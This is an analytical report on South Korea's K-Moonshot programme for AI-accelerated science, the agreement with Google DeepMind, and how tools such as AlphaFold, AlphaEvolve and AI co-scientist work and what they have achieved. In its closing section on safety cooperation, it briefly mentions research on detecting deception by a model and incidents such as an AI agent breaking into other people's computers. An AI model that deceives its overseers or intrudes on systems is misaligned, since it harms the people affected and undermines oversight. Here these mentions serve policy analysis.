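K-Moonshot is the South Korean government's programme for speeding up science with AI. It aims to double the country's research productivity by 2030 and complete twelve national missions, from new drugs to quantum computers, by 2035. Google DeepMind and the science ministry presented their agreement as a contribution to the programme, but Google DeepMind's announced role is narrow. It would exchange researchers with the programme's new research centre, advise on one of the twelve missions and work in a few fields that overlap with some of the others.

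The ministry explained the programme on 25 February 2026 in a strategy paper, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)*. The ministry believes science has entered a "fifth paradigm", in which AI takes part in every stage of research, from forming hypotheses to analysing results. It thinks South Korea is strong in biology, semiconductors and AI, but worries mainly that the country's research data are scarce and scattered, and that institutes and companies don't pool their abilities.

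K-Moonshot is modelled on the American Genesis Mission and South Korea's own G7 Project, which ran from 1992 to 2001. The Genesis Mission aims to double American research productivity within ten years, and K-Moonshot aims to do the same in South Korea in less than five. The G7 Project cost 3.6 trillion won, and companies paid more than half. It produced a Korean high-speed train and the first commercial use of CDMA, a mobile phone technology. It is much harder to observe whether research productivity has doubled than whether a train runs.

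### The citation target

The ministry measures productivity by South Korea's share of the world's most cited 1% of scientific papers. The share was 4.1% in 2023, and the target for 2030 is 8.2%, which would put the country roughly fifth in the world.

Productivity is output divided by input, such as discoveries per researcher or per won. The citation share does not account for input. If South Korea had twice as many equally good scientists, its share would nearly double, even though each scientist would produce no more.

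South Korea's share of the top 1% most cited papers also depends on other countries' output. If AI made scientists twice as productive everywhere, South Korea would meet its goal in substance, but its share would stay at 4.1%. According to American figures cited in *과학을 위한 AI(AI4Science) 연구의 패러다임을 바꾸다*, by 강 and 유, the number of science and engineering papers published worldwide rose from 1.95 million in 2010 to 3.34 million in 2022. At that pace, it would grow by another 37% or so between 2023 and 2030, and the number of papers in the top 1% would grow at the same rate. South Korea would then need about 2.7 times as many highly cited papers, rather than twice as many, to double its share.

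In other respects it is easier. The strategy paper cites a 2025 preprint in which researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because successful scientists with large budgets may be quicker to adopt it. But if papers that use AI attract more citations for whatever reason, South Korea could raise its share by moving scientists into fashionable subjects.

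International papers can also raise the national figure. The ministry hasn't specified how it counts a paper with authors from several countries. If each country gets full credit, a Korean biologist who contributes one experiment to a large Google DeepMind paper raises the figure as much as one who led the work.

The target has one advantage over a simple count of papers, because mass-produced papers seldom reach the top 1%. 강 and 유 describe strong pressure on academics to publish, and cite a Stanford analysis in which the share of computer science papers with signs of AI-written text rose from about 2.5% to 17.5% within a few years. The citation share is a fair measure of South Korea's scientific influence relative to other countries, but a poor measure of productivity. The ministry could easily improve the measure by also publishing the number of researchers and the money spent.

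### Data, chips and robot laboratories

The ministry wants to start by pooling research data from 23 government-funded institutes, the science and technology universities and other public research bodies. Much of the work is cleaning and labelling the data so that an AI model can learn from them. To encourage scientists to share data they might still publish from, the ministry plans to count shared data as a research achievement and is considering a platform where institutes could trade data.

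The second resource is computing. The ministry promises more than 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, for science. About 30% of the 8,500 GPUs in the country's next supercomputer, or some 2,550, would go to AI research. The ministry expects at least 3,000 more from a government bulk purchase, 2,500 from facilities for biology and materials science, and 200 from university AI centres. The total is about 8,250, which leaves little room for a shortfall, and the ministry marks the bulk-purchase figure, the largest, as subject to change.

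The supercomputer is also late. In November 2024 the government aimed to have it running in the first half of 2026, after raising its budget from 292.9 billion to 448.3 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Securing AI Computing Resources to Become a Leading R&D Institution*. By February 2026 the ministry was aiming for the second half of the year.

The February list of AI models for particular fields covered biology, materials, batteries, semiconductors and displays, earth science, and mathematics, with Korean general-purpose models as their common base. In June the ministry started six such projects with 22.5 billion won in funding until 2029, iNews24 reported, and by then the list also included energy. The funding averages less than 4 billion won per project, which might pay for adapting an existing model but not for training a large one from scratch.

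Finally, the ministry wants laboratories where robots run experiments day and night and an AI system uses the results to choose the next one. 강 and 유 give the example of Polybot, a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that cut the time needed to test a hypothesis about conductive plastics from months to days. The Korea Institute of Materials Science built an automated laboratory in 2025. K-Moonshot would begin with biology and materials, and would add the robots' results to the national data pool.

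Much of this was not yet in place in the autumn. At a seminar on 10 November, the ministry promised to standardise and open data and to build computing infrastructure, according to *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”* (송, 2026).

### The twelve missions

The ministry collected ideas for missions from public research bodies and from an open call, which brought in 1,786 proposals in a month. It assessed them on market prospects, foreign competition, Korean strengths and how much AI could help. The February paper listed twelve candidates. All twelve seem to have been kept, since they reappear in The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*, from March, and in DigitalToday's report of a ministry briefing in June. The table gives the goals from the February paper.

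| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Goal for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | AI methods to propose, design and improve drugs | Ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Treatments for spinal injury, speech loss and Parkinson's disease | Treatments for blindness, dementia and depression |
| Ships with small nuclear reactors | Basic design and tested main components (by 2029) | Full design complete, construction begun |
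| Nuclear fusion | Design of a demonstration reactor | Electricity from that reactor |
| Solar cells | 30% efficiency at 200 cm² | 35% efficiency at 800 cm², with storage and microgrids |
| Humanoid robots | Korean robots for housework and care | Robots that live alongside people |
| General AI for robots and machines | Core technology | Use throughout industry and daily life |
| Data centres in space | Core technology tested in space | Launch and trial service |
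| Rare earths | Full replacement of heavy rare earths | Minimal use of light rare earths (by 2033) |
| AI scientist | AI and researchers devise and test hypotheses together | Fully autonomous discovery |
| AI chips | Core technology for tiny and stacked chips | Chips for very large models and for devices |
| Quantum computing | A fully Korean quantum computer | 1,000 industrial problems solved |

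Some of these goals are easy to check, such as a solar cell reaching 35% efficiency. The goal of "robots that live alongside people" is harder to check because it is vague enough to include machines already on sale. The drug goal is clear but looks very ambitious, because clinical trials usually take years even if AI designs the molecule quickly, and a drug then needs time to reach blockbuster sales.

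By March, 161 companies had joined the programme. The ministry planned to attract them with priority access to national research data, large experimental facilities and GPUs, and with a share of the intellectual property. Neither Google DeepMind nor the ministry has said that their agreement includes any of these benefits.

The chip mission has the most visible industrial backing. Its steering and technical committees began work on 14 October with Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and the equipment maker Jusung Engineering, according to *K-문샷 반도체 미션 가동…정부-삼성-SK 뭉쳐 반도체 성능 100배 개선 도전* (송, 2026). The goal is to improve computing performance and power consumption a hundredfold by developing transistors, memory and packaging together.

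### Programme directors and their budgets

Each mission has a programme director who, under the February plan, designs the projects, checks them against milestones, changes their aims where necessary and decides which continue. The Asia Business Daily's *K-Moonshot Faces First Major Test* traces the arrangement to DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers have unusual freedom to start and stop projects.

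The ministry had hoped to name the directors in March. It appointed them on 27 May, when it launched the K-Moonshot Task Force in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony*. Bae heads the task force. The directors include academics from KAIST and Seoul National University, as well as company executives, Asia Education Review reported.

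It is less clear how much money the directors control. The February paper has no total budget. The plan draws on part of the public institutes' research funds, on projects that other ministries are already running or planning, and on new projects that might enter the 2027 budget. A ministry's existing projects join K-Moonshot only after talks between that ministry and the director. Directors were also to help plan the 2027 budget for new projects, which is less authority than deciding it.

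The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government think tank, saw this as a weakness. In a brief published on 15 June, it argued that directors need authority over budgets and the power to change projects, according to Park (2026), in *Budget Authority for Program Directors Crucial for 'K-Moonshot' Success*. The ministry then issued a directive on the directors' powers, which took effect on 30 June. 이데일리's *과기정통부, K-문샷 PD에 기획·조정 권한 준다* (2026) describes these as powers of planning and coordination. Such a directive normally binds only the ministry that issues it, so a director would still need the cooperation of other ministries, such as the health ministry. The February paper proposed a special law for K-Moonshot, which could solve this problem.

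The first crisis came in the AI Scientist Mission, the mission that matters most to Google DeepMind. Minhyung Lee, chief executive of the company Astheromorph, became its director in May and, within about three weeks, offered to resign amid a dispute over the vetting of directors and conflicts of interest. This risk is inherent in the role, because a director who runs a company in the same field can shape projects that might benefit that company. The ministry deliberately recruited directors from industry, including the head of Daedong Robotics, who directs the mission on humanoid robots.

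On 18 June the ministry said it would carry on without recruiting a successor, but on 7 August it advertised the post and planned to appoint someone in September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science Ministry Invites Applications for K-Moonshot AI Scientist Mission PD*. The first directors had been chosen through ministries' recommendations and internal selection rather than open competition. Even on that schedule, the mission would be without a director for about three months.

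In September a meeting of ministers approved a roadmap for the whole programme, which gave the remaining directors an agreed plan to work from.

### What the research centre is for

The National Science AI Research Center is meant to make K-Moonshot's shared resources usable. A chemist may have no GPUs, no clean data and no idea which model to choose, and the February paper describes a centre that would help with all three. It would run a platform with prepared datasets, a catalogue of Korean and foreign data, and computing power from commercial clouds and public institutes. The centre would also host AI models, test them on benchmarks and lend out specialists to set up models for particular experiments.

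The most ambitious task is the autonomous "AI scientist", which would read the literature, propose a hypothesis, have a robot laboratory test it, analyse the result and use it to form the next hypothesis, without a person directing each step. The ministry hopes it will eventually make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Two public institutes, ETRI (electronics and telecommunications) and KISTI (scientific information), were to build the platform quickly, and the centre would then run and improve it.

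The ministry also planned for the centre to be a meeting place, with an open laboratory offering robot arms and unlimited use of the latest language models, and part-time posts so that scientists could join without leaving their institutes. Moving data from an institute to the centre would need a special exemption, agreed with the National Intelligence Service. Visiting Google DeepMind researchers would presumably face at least as much scrutiny, since the agency has a say even over data moving between two Korean public bodies.

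It is unclear whether the centre opened in May as planned. Yongkyun Yoo was already its director when he met Hassabis in April. By August it belonged to the National Research Council of Science & Technology, which oversees the public institutes, and the new director of the AI Scientist Mission was to be based there. The centre therefore existed as an organisation by the summer, but it may not yet have been a working national platform. The ministry doesn't appear to have published an opening date, an address or a headcount.

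### Where Google DeepMind fits in

The ministry sees the centre as the base for joint research and exchanges. Google DeepMind's post, however, mentions it only as an example of Korean infrastructure, and says the company hopes to collaborate with the government as it invests in such projects.

Google DeepMind is more specific about the AI Scientist Project. It offers joint research and technical advice on "ways to best integrate the system", meaning its own AI co-scientist. This help is useful because Google DeepMind knows the tool best, but it also makes the company both an adviser to the project and a possible supplier. A ministry that wants to know whether a rival system would work better should therefore seek independent advice.

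The drug mission is the other clear match. The February plan gives AI biology hubs a role in it, and Google DeepMind named the ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs among its first possible partners. AlphaFold and AlphaGenome deal with proteins and genes, which are common starting points for new drugs. They can't shorten a clinical trial, so they would help more with the 2030 goal of better design methods than with the goal of ten finished drugs.

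The remaining overlaps are looser. Google DeepMind lists energy among its fields, and two missions concern fusion and solar cells. But its only concrete energy proposal for South Korea is to use weather forecasts to manage renewable power on the grid, which would not improve the efficiency of solar cells. The mission on brain–computer interfaces belongs to the life sciences, but it depends on electrodes, surgery and low-power chips, and none of the tools on offer is designed for those.

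Neither side has announced a role for Google DeepMind in the other seven missions, which are nuclear ships, humanoid robots, general AI for machines, space data centres, rare earths, chips and quantum computing. The company works on robots with Hyundai's Boston Dynamics, but under a separate commercial arrangement. Weather and climate are among the main subjects of the agreement but are not a K-Moonshot mission. The closest match is the planned earth-science model, which is part of the programme's shared resources.

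### The talks on AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve

The government's talks about adopting AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve, which ZDNet Korea reported on 20 May, fit this plan. Under the February paper, the AI scientist platform would connect commercial AI agents with those of public institutes and with winning entries from a competition. The paper also proposed helping researchers subscribe to partner companies' services, so the research centre might pay for subscriptions to the two tools.

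Neither side appears to have announced a result from the talks. The timing was unlucky, because the director best placed to decide how the tools should fit into the AI Scientist Mission took office a week after the report and was leaving by mid-June. The ministry could have continued the talks without a director, and Yoo's centre would be the natural place to try the tools.

South Korea can use both Google's tools and its own. The mission's plan is to bring in private technology now and develop better technology over the longer term. AI co-scientist already does part of what the mission is meant to achieve by 2030, so Korean researchers could start with it while ETRI and KISTI build theirs. Testing both systems on the same research problems would then show whether the Korean one was catching up.

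## The Google science models offered to Korean researchers

Google DeepMind named five systems in its announcement. Three of them, AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, make predictions that scientists can compare with measurements. AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a computer program and keeps those that do best on an automatic test, so it can try thousands without human help. AI co-scientist proposes research ideas, which scientists have to test with laboratory experiments.

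| System | Input | Output | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | The sequence of a protein | Its three-dimensional structure | Structures measured in laboratories |
| AlphaGenome | Up to 1 million letters of DNA | Gene activity, and how a mutation changes it | Measurements on cells |
| WeatherNext | The current state of the atmosphere | Many possible forecasts for 15 days | The weather that follows |
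| AlphaEvolve | A working program and an automatic test | A better program | The automatic test |
| AI co-scientist | A research goal in ordinary language | Ranked hypotheses and experiments | New experiments |

### AlphaFold and its Korean users

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, partly by comparing that sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses information like this to predict the position of each atom and estimate how reliable each part of the structure is.

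AlphaFold's main successes are several years old. AlphaFold 2 won an international prediction contest in 2020 by a wide margin, and Google DeepMind later published more than 200 million predicted protein structures. AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

Other groups have since matched or surpassed AlphaFold. Boltz-2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and companies can use it freely. In February 2026 Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs described a private system that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of proteins combined with drug-like molecules. Korean scientists who use AlphaFold therefore don't get Alphabet's best system.

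Google DeepMind says more than 85,000 researchers in Korea use AlphaFold but doesn't explain what it counts as use. South Korea has roughly 600,000 researchers in all fields, most of them at companies, so that would be about one in seven, which seems high for a biology tool. The count may include students and people who looked up a single protein in the public database.

Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University co-authored the 2021 paper on AlphaFold's second version, and his group helped develop ColabFold, a faster version that runs in a web browser. Minkyung Baek, the lead author of the rival system RoseTTAFold, now works at the same university. The university therefore has experts well placed to judge what Google DeepMind offers.

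### AlphaGenome and WeatherNext

Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for building proteins. Much of the rest affects when and where genes are active, so a mutation there can cause disease without changing any protein. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome reads a stretch of up to 1 million DNA letters and predicts, letter by letter, properties such as how a cell cuts and joins its RNA copies of a gene. To study a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the normal and mutated sequences and compares the results.

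Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome in June 2025 and reported that it matched or beat the best outside models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting mutation effects. The company also said that the model has trouble with stretches of DNA that control a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and that it has not been validated for predicting the health of individual people. Korean biologists could use AlphaGenome to decide which of several hundred mutations to study first, but doctors shouldn't use it for diagnosis.

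Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere develops. The model produces many forecasts from the same starting conditions, so a forecaster can see how likely a storm is and where it will probably go. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that the second version of WeatherNext beat the first on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast time it compared.

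WeatherNext divides the globe into cells a quarter of a degree on each side. At Seoul's latitude, each cell covers about 610 square kilometres, roughly the area of the city. This resolution is fine enough to follow a typhoon but too coarse to predict a downpour over one district or clouds over one solar farm. Google DeepMind proposes using the model to help run renewable energy on Korean grids, which would probably require the two sides to combine it with a more detailed local model.

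### How AlphaEvolve works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator, a second program that runs each new version and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats the same steps (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It picks an earlier program from its database and sends it to Gemini, along with some other good attempts and their scores. Gemini suggests a change to the code, the evaluator scores the new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the result. Programs with high scores are more likely to be picked for further changes, but the database also keeps some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

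A simplified version of one of Google's own uses shows the loop at work. Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of processor cores, its remaining memory goes to waste. Suppose machine A has 4 cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory free, while machine B has 4 cores and 40 GB. Three jobs arrive in this order:

- a job that needs 2 cores and 4 GB
- a job that needs 4 cores and 36 GB
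- another job that needs 2 cores and 4 GB

The evaluator's score is the number of jobs that the program manages to place.

The starting program gives each machine a priority of −(c + m), where c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. For the first job, A gets −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1.0 and B gets −(0.5 + 0.1) = −0.6, so the job goes to B. Neither machine can then take the second job, because A has too little memory and B has only 2 cores left. The third job fits on A, so the program has placed two jobs and scores 2.

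Gemini then generates two changes. One contains a bug, places no jobs and scores 0. The other changes the priority to −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The new terms, m/c and c/m, add up to 2 if the job uses equal shares of cores and memory, and to more if the shares differ. A now gets −3.0 and B gets −5.8, so the first job goes to A. B still has all its cores for the second job, A takes the third, and the program scores 3. AlphaEvolve would probably build its next attempts on this version.

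The jobs in this example are invented, but the longer formula is the one AlphaEvolve found for Google. Google tested it in a simulator on past workloads and then on recent ones that AlphaEvolve had not been given. Google now uses the formula in all its data centres, recovering an average of 0.7% of its computing resources.

### AlphaEvolve's results and its critics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Most of the computing in AI is matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. By applying this method to blocks of numbers, a computer can multiply larger N×N matrices in about N^2.792 steps, according to *Lectures on AI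 for Mathematics* (2026). Strassen's method needs about N^2.807.

For extremely large matrices, mathematicians already knew methods with a much lower exponent. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* described how AlphaEvolve had helped lower the best known exponent.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

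*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, and on a simple one they beat the published record with a few dollars' worth of model use. AlphaEvolve did best where small improvements to a program produced small improvements in the score, and sometimes did poorly on other problems.

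Other users have found the preparation much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A likely reason is that a mathematical problem often has a built-in score, such as the number of spheres, while other users may notice a missing requirement only when they see a solution that violates it.

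The most serious criticism is that a much simpler method can do nearly as well as AlphaEvolve. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked Gemini for a batch of programs, showed it a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asked for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, the method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of nine mathematical problems. It did far worse on the problem of touching spheres, reaching only 438.

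Novikov and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests: results got clearly worse without the evolutionary steps. Different models may explain part of the disagreement. The AlphaEvolve team used Gemini 2.0 and the critics used Gemini 2.5, and a better model may depend less on evolutionary search.

Gideoni and colleagues also showed how much results depend on the way people describe a problem. On one problem where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They rewrote the problem so that a program could search a wider range of solutions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

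South Korea may therefore gain more from scientists who can describe a problem well than from access to AlphaEvolve. Researchers can also use free alternatives. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for instance, describes an open-source program that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### Why AlphaEvolve needs a reliable score

AlphaEvolve improves whatever the evaluator measures, as *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) points out, so a mistake in the evaluator can ruin the result. If the engineer in the data-centre example forgot to make the evaluator check memory, the starting program would get a perfect score of 3 even though it sends the 36 GB job to machine A, which has only 8 GB. AlphaEvolve could not improve on that score, and the job would crash in a real data centre.

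Mathematicians can guard against errors with a second, stricter check. The researchers who lowered the matrix exponent in August let AlphaEvolve search with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, then recalculated the final answer in exact fractions to make sure the record wasn't the result of a rounding error.

Grid operators have to decide how much each power plant should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading any lines. Engineers call the full version of this task the AC optimal power flow problem. Operators need a new answer every few minutes, and no existing method is both fast and robust, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization with Graph Neural Networks for Optimal Power Flow* (2022).

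Google had trained a neural network to answer quickly, but only 14% of its answers were feasible, meaning they respected all the limits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve helped raise the share to more than 88%. An operator who needed an answer every five minutes could still get about 35 infeasible ones a day, which conventional software would have to repair.

Kohli says AlphaEvolve demonstrated the benefit for power grids "in simulations", and a Korean operator would need to know what those simulations included. If they left out a sudden drop in wind or the failure of a major line, a program that did well in them could still fail when one of these events happened on a real grid. Engineers can reduce the risk by building physical laws into the neural network. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a grid model called GENCO that has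 special layers for this purpose. A computer can also quickly check whether a proposed answer respects the grid's limits before anyone acts on it.

AlphaEvolve has helped with steps of drug research that have a known right answer, although no computer can quickly check whether a drug works in patients. The American software company Schrödinger used it to make models of the forces between atoms run about four times faster. Engineers can check such models against slower, more exact calculations. AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in finding genetic variants by 30%.

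It would be much riskier to let AlphaEvolve design the drug itself. The evaluator would have to rely on another model's estimates, such as how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. After thousands of attempts, the highest scores might go to molecules whose estimates were wrong. Laboratory tests could catch these errors, but they would be slower than the search. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks with AlphaEvolve, while a simple test of drug combinations on cancer cells takes three or four days. Zitnik (2026) makes the same distinction in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* and adds that each biomedical test is expensive and gives only part of the answer.

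### How AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

AI co-scientist replaces the automatic test with the judgement of a language model. A scientist describes a research goal, and several agents then work on it. In the published experiments, all of them were copies of Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a paper first released as *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe the main ones:

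- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent reviews them and looks for errors and earlier work.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate.
- The Evolution agent combines or improves the leading ones.
- The Meta-review agent collects common criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

The comparisons form a tournament with Elo ratings, as in chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1200 points, gains points when it wins and drops points when it loses. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with 1400 points should beat one with 1200 about 76% of the time. The Evolution agent adds its revised versions as new entries, and the originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea.

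Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But the ratings measure how well a hypothesis does in Gemini's comparisons, and a well-written false hypothesis might win many of them. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent evidence.

Human experts favored AI co-scientist less strongly than the ratings suggest. On 11 research goals, they ranked its answers and those of three ordinary AI models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). AI co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 that each system would average if all four were equally good.

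### From a prompt to leukaemia cells

Researchers looking for new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, asked AI co-scientist for a ranked list of drugs that nobody had yet tried against AML, even in a laboratory. They gave the system no expert feedback or extra data.

One of AI co-scientist's suggestions was KIRA6, which blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells survive when misfolded proteins build up inside them. According to the system's own review, scientists had already studied IRE1α in AML, but not with KIRA6, and the idea was moderately new. Experts then chose KIRA6, nanvuranlat and leflunomide from the list for laboratory testing.

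The laboratory tested KIRA6 on four AML cell lines and, for comparison, on TK6, a line of blood cells without leukaemia. The table shows the concentration that halved growth, in nanomoles per litre (nM). A lower number means the drug is more powerful against those cells.

| Cell line | Concentration | Compared with TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | Slightly more sensitive |
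| TK6 (no leukaemia) | 180 nM | – |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | About 5 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | About 10 times less sensitive |

A dose of KIRA6 that stopped KG-1a cells might spare healthy ones. A dose high enough to work against HL-60 or MOLM-13 would do more harm to the comparison cells than to the cancer. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a, but they would need to test more cell lines of that type to be confident. The other two drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, the only line reported for them.

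KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound, not an approved medicine, so nobody knows a safe dose for patients. It would need animal studies and clinical trials like any new drug, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing an approved one.

### Other tests of AI co-scientist

The team's other AML experiments also had mixed results. Experts chose five drugs from 30 suggestions. Most of the five already had some evidence behind them, and three slowed the growth of cancer cells. Two of seven drug combinations worked better than the same drugs used separately in both cell lines tested. These rates are respectable, but many cancer drugs harm cancer cells in a dish. Researchers would also have to test an oncologist's own list to find out whether AI co-scientist chooses better drugs than an oncologist does.

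In a study of liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, experts chose three of the system's proposed targets. Drugs against two of these targets reduced scarring in small clumps of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer medicine.

In the most famous test of AI co-scientist, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. The team had already found, but not yet published, that these pieces take the tails of different viruses and use them to enter new hosts. AI co-scientist ranked this answer first after two days.

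However, the team had already published part of the answer in a 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to AI co-scientist. The system still had to work out that the tails came from many kinds of virus, which was a useful step but a much smaller one than discovering the whole mechanism.

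Google advertises larger time savings than the evidence supports. Kelly and Douraghy (2025) write in *How Google Public Sector and Google DeepMind can power the Genesis Mission* that AI co-scientist can shorten hypothesis development "from years to days". The scientists who took part in the experiments said it saved them days or weeks. In the AML study, an expert needed less than an hour to write the request and about three hours to review the results.

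The system also relies on freely available papers, a weakness that more computing won't remove. It can miss work behind paywalls, and it has little information on failed experiments because scientists seldom publish them. South Korea could help, since AI co-scientist can search a private collection of papers and data, and the ministry plans to pool results from its public institutes. If the institutes included their failed experiments, the system could avoid suggesting them.

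Independent tests of such systems are still rare. *When AI Does Science* (2025) shows how one could be done, although it covers a different system, Kosmos. It treats every result from Kosmos as a guess that might be false and compares it with what a simple statistical model would produce by chance. The AI Scientist Project could test AI co-scientist the same way before the government commits to it.

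### Terms of use in late 2026

The Korean agreement could make the biggest difference for AI co-scientist, because Korean researchers can use the other four systems, at least in part, without the agreement. Universities mostly have easier access than companies.

Anyone, including a company, can download and run AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 is more useful for drug research but has stricter terms. Scientists can use it for free on a public server for non-commercial work, and academics can request the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to run their own copy. AlphaGenome is available for non-commercial research through an online service, and Google DeepMind released its weights on similar terms in January 2026. Under these terms, a Korean drug company that joined K-Moonshot couldn't use AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome in its commercial work. It could use Boltz-2 instead, or negotiate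 with Google.

Google provides WeatherNext's forecasts through its cloud data services, so users don't need to run the model.

AlphaEvolve has been open to all Google Cloud customers since 9 July 2026, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Google keeps AlphaEvolve's code secret, but customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send Google only the scores. A Korean institute could therefore keep confidential test data on its own computers, but it would have to show Google the program it wanted to improve. The announcement includes results from 16 organisations, none of them Korean.

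Google has offered AI co-scientist more selectively, first to chosen research groups and then through its agreements with governments. South Korea was still discussing its adoption in May. Korean scientists may soon have another way to get similar tools. At its 2026 developer conference, Google announced Gemini for Science, a collection of experimental tools that includes help with generating hypotheses, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグルのAIが研究のボトルネックを解消、計算・仮説・文献を支援する「Gemini for Science」* (2026).

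## The agreement's AI safety provisions

According to DigitalToday, the ministry and Google DeepMind plan to study safety frameworks and model safeguards together, and to discuss evaluation and testing methods with the Korean AI Safety Institute. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Safeguards are measures that keep an AI system within permitted behaviour, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon.

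Google DeepMind described this work in more general terms, promising to collaborate with the institute "on research and best practices". The ministry's version is more ambitious, because a company uses its safety framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Korean researchers who helped improve the framework might influence those decisions a little. Neither side has named a research topic, a model to test or a date for publishing results.

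### Four kinds of safety cooperation

A government and an AI company can cooperate on safety in at least four ways. Their scientists can research a problem together, such as how to detect deception by a model, and publish what they learn. The company can give government testers access to a new model before release, so that they can try to make it do dangerous things while the company still has time to fix it. The company can tell officials about incidents, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking into someone else's computers. The government can also have the power to delay a model's release until the company has dealt with a problem.

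| Kind of cooperation | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Yes, on frameworks and safeguards | Yes, on named topics |
| Access before release | None reported | Priority access to frontier models; model testing since 2023 |
| Incident information | None reported | None announced |
| Power to delay a release | None reported | None; the agreement is voluntary |

The planned talks about testing methods count as research. Google and the institute could discuss how to measure a model's hacking ability without Google handing over an unreleased version of Gemini. The unpublished memorandum may contain more, but if the ministry had obtained early access, it would probably have announced it.

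Almost seven months after the signing, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview that it still had to secure access to models before their release, as ZDNet Korea's 김 (2026) reported in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, he said, so South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules as well as better testing skills. He was speaking of developers in general, but his comments also suggest that Google had not yet given the institute this access to Gemini.

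The Korean terms are not unusually weak. In October 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute agreed with Anthropic to exchange information and best practices on evaluating models, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025).

### The Seoul commitments

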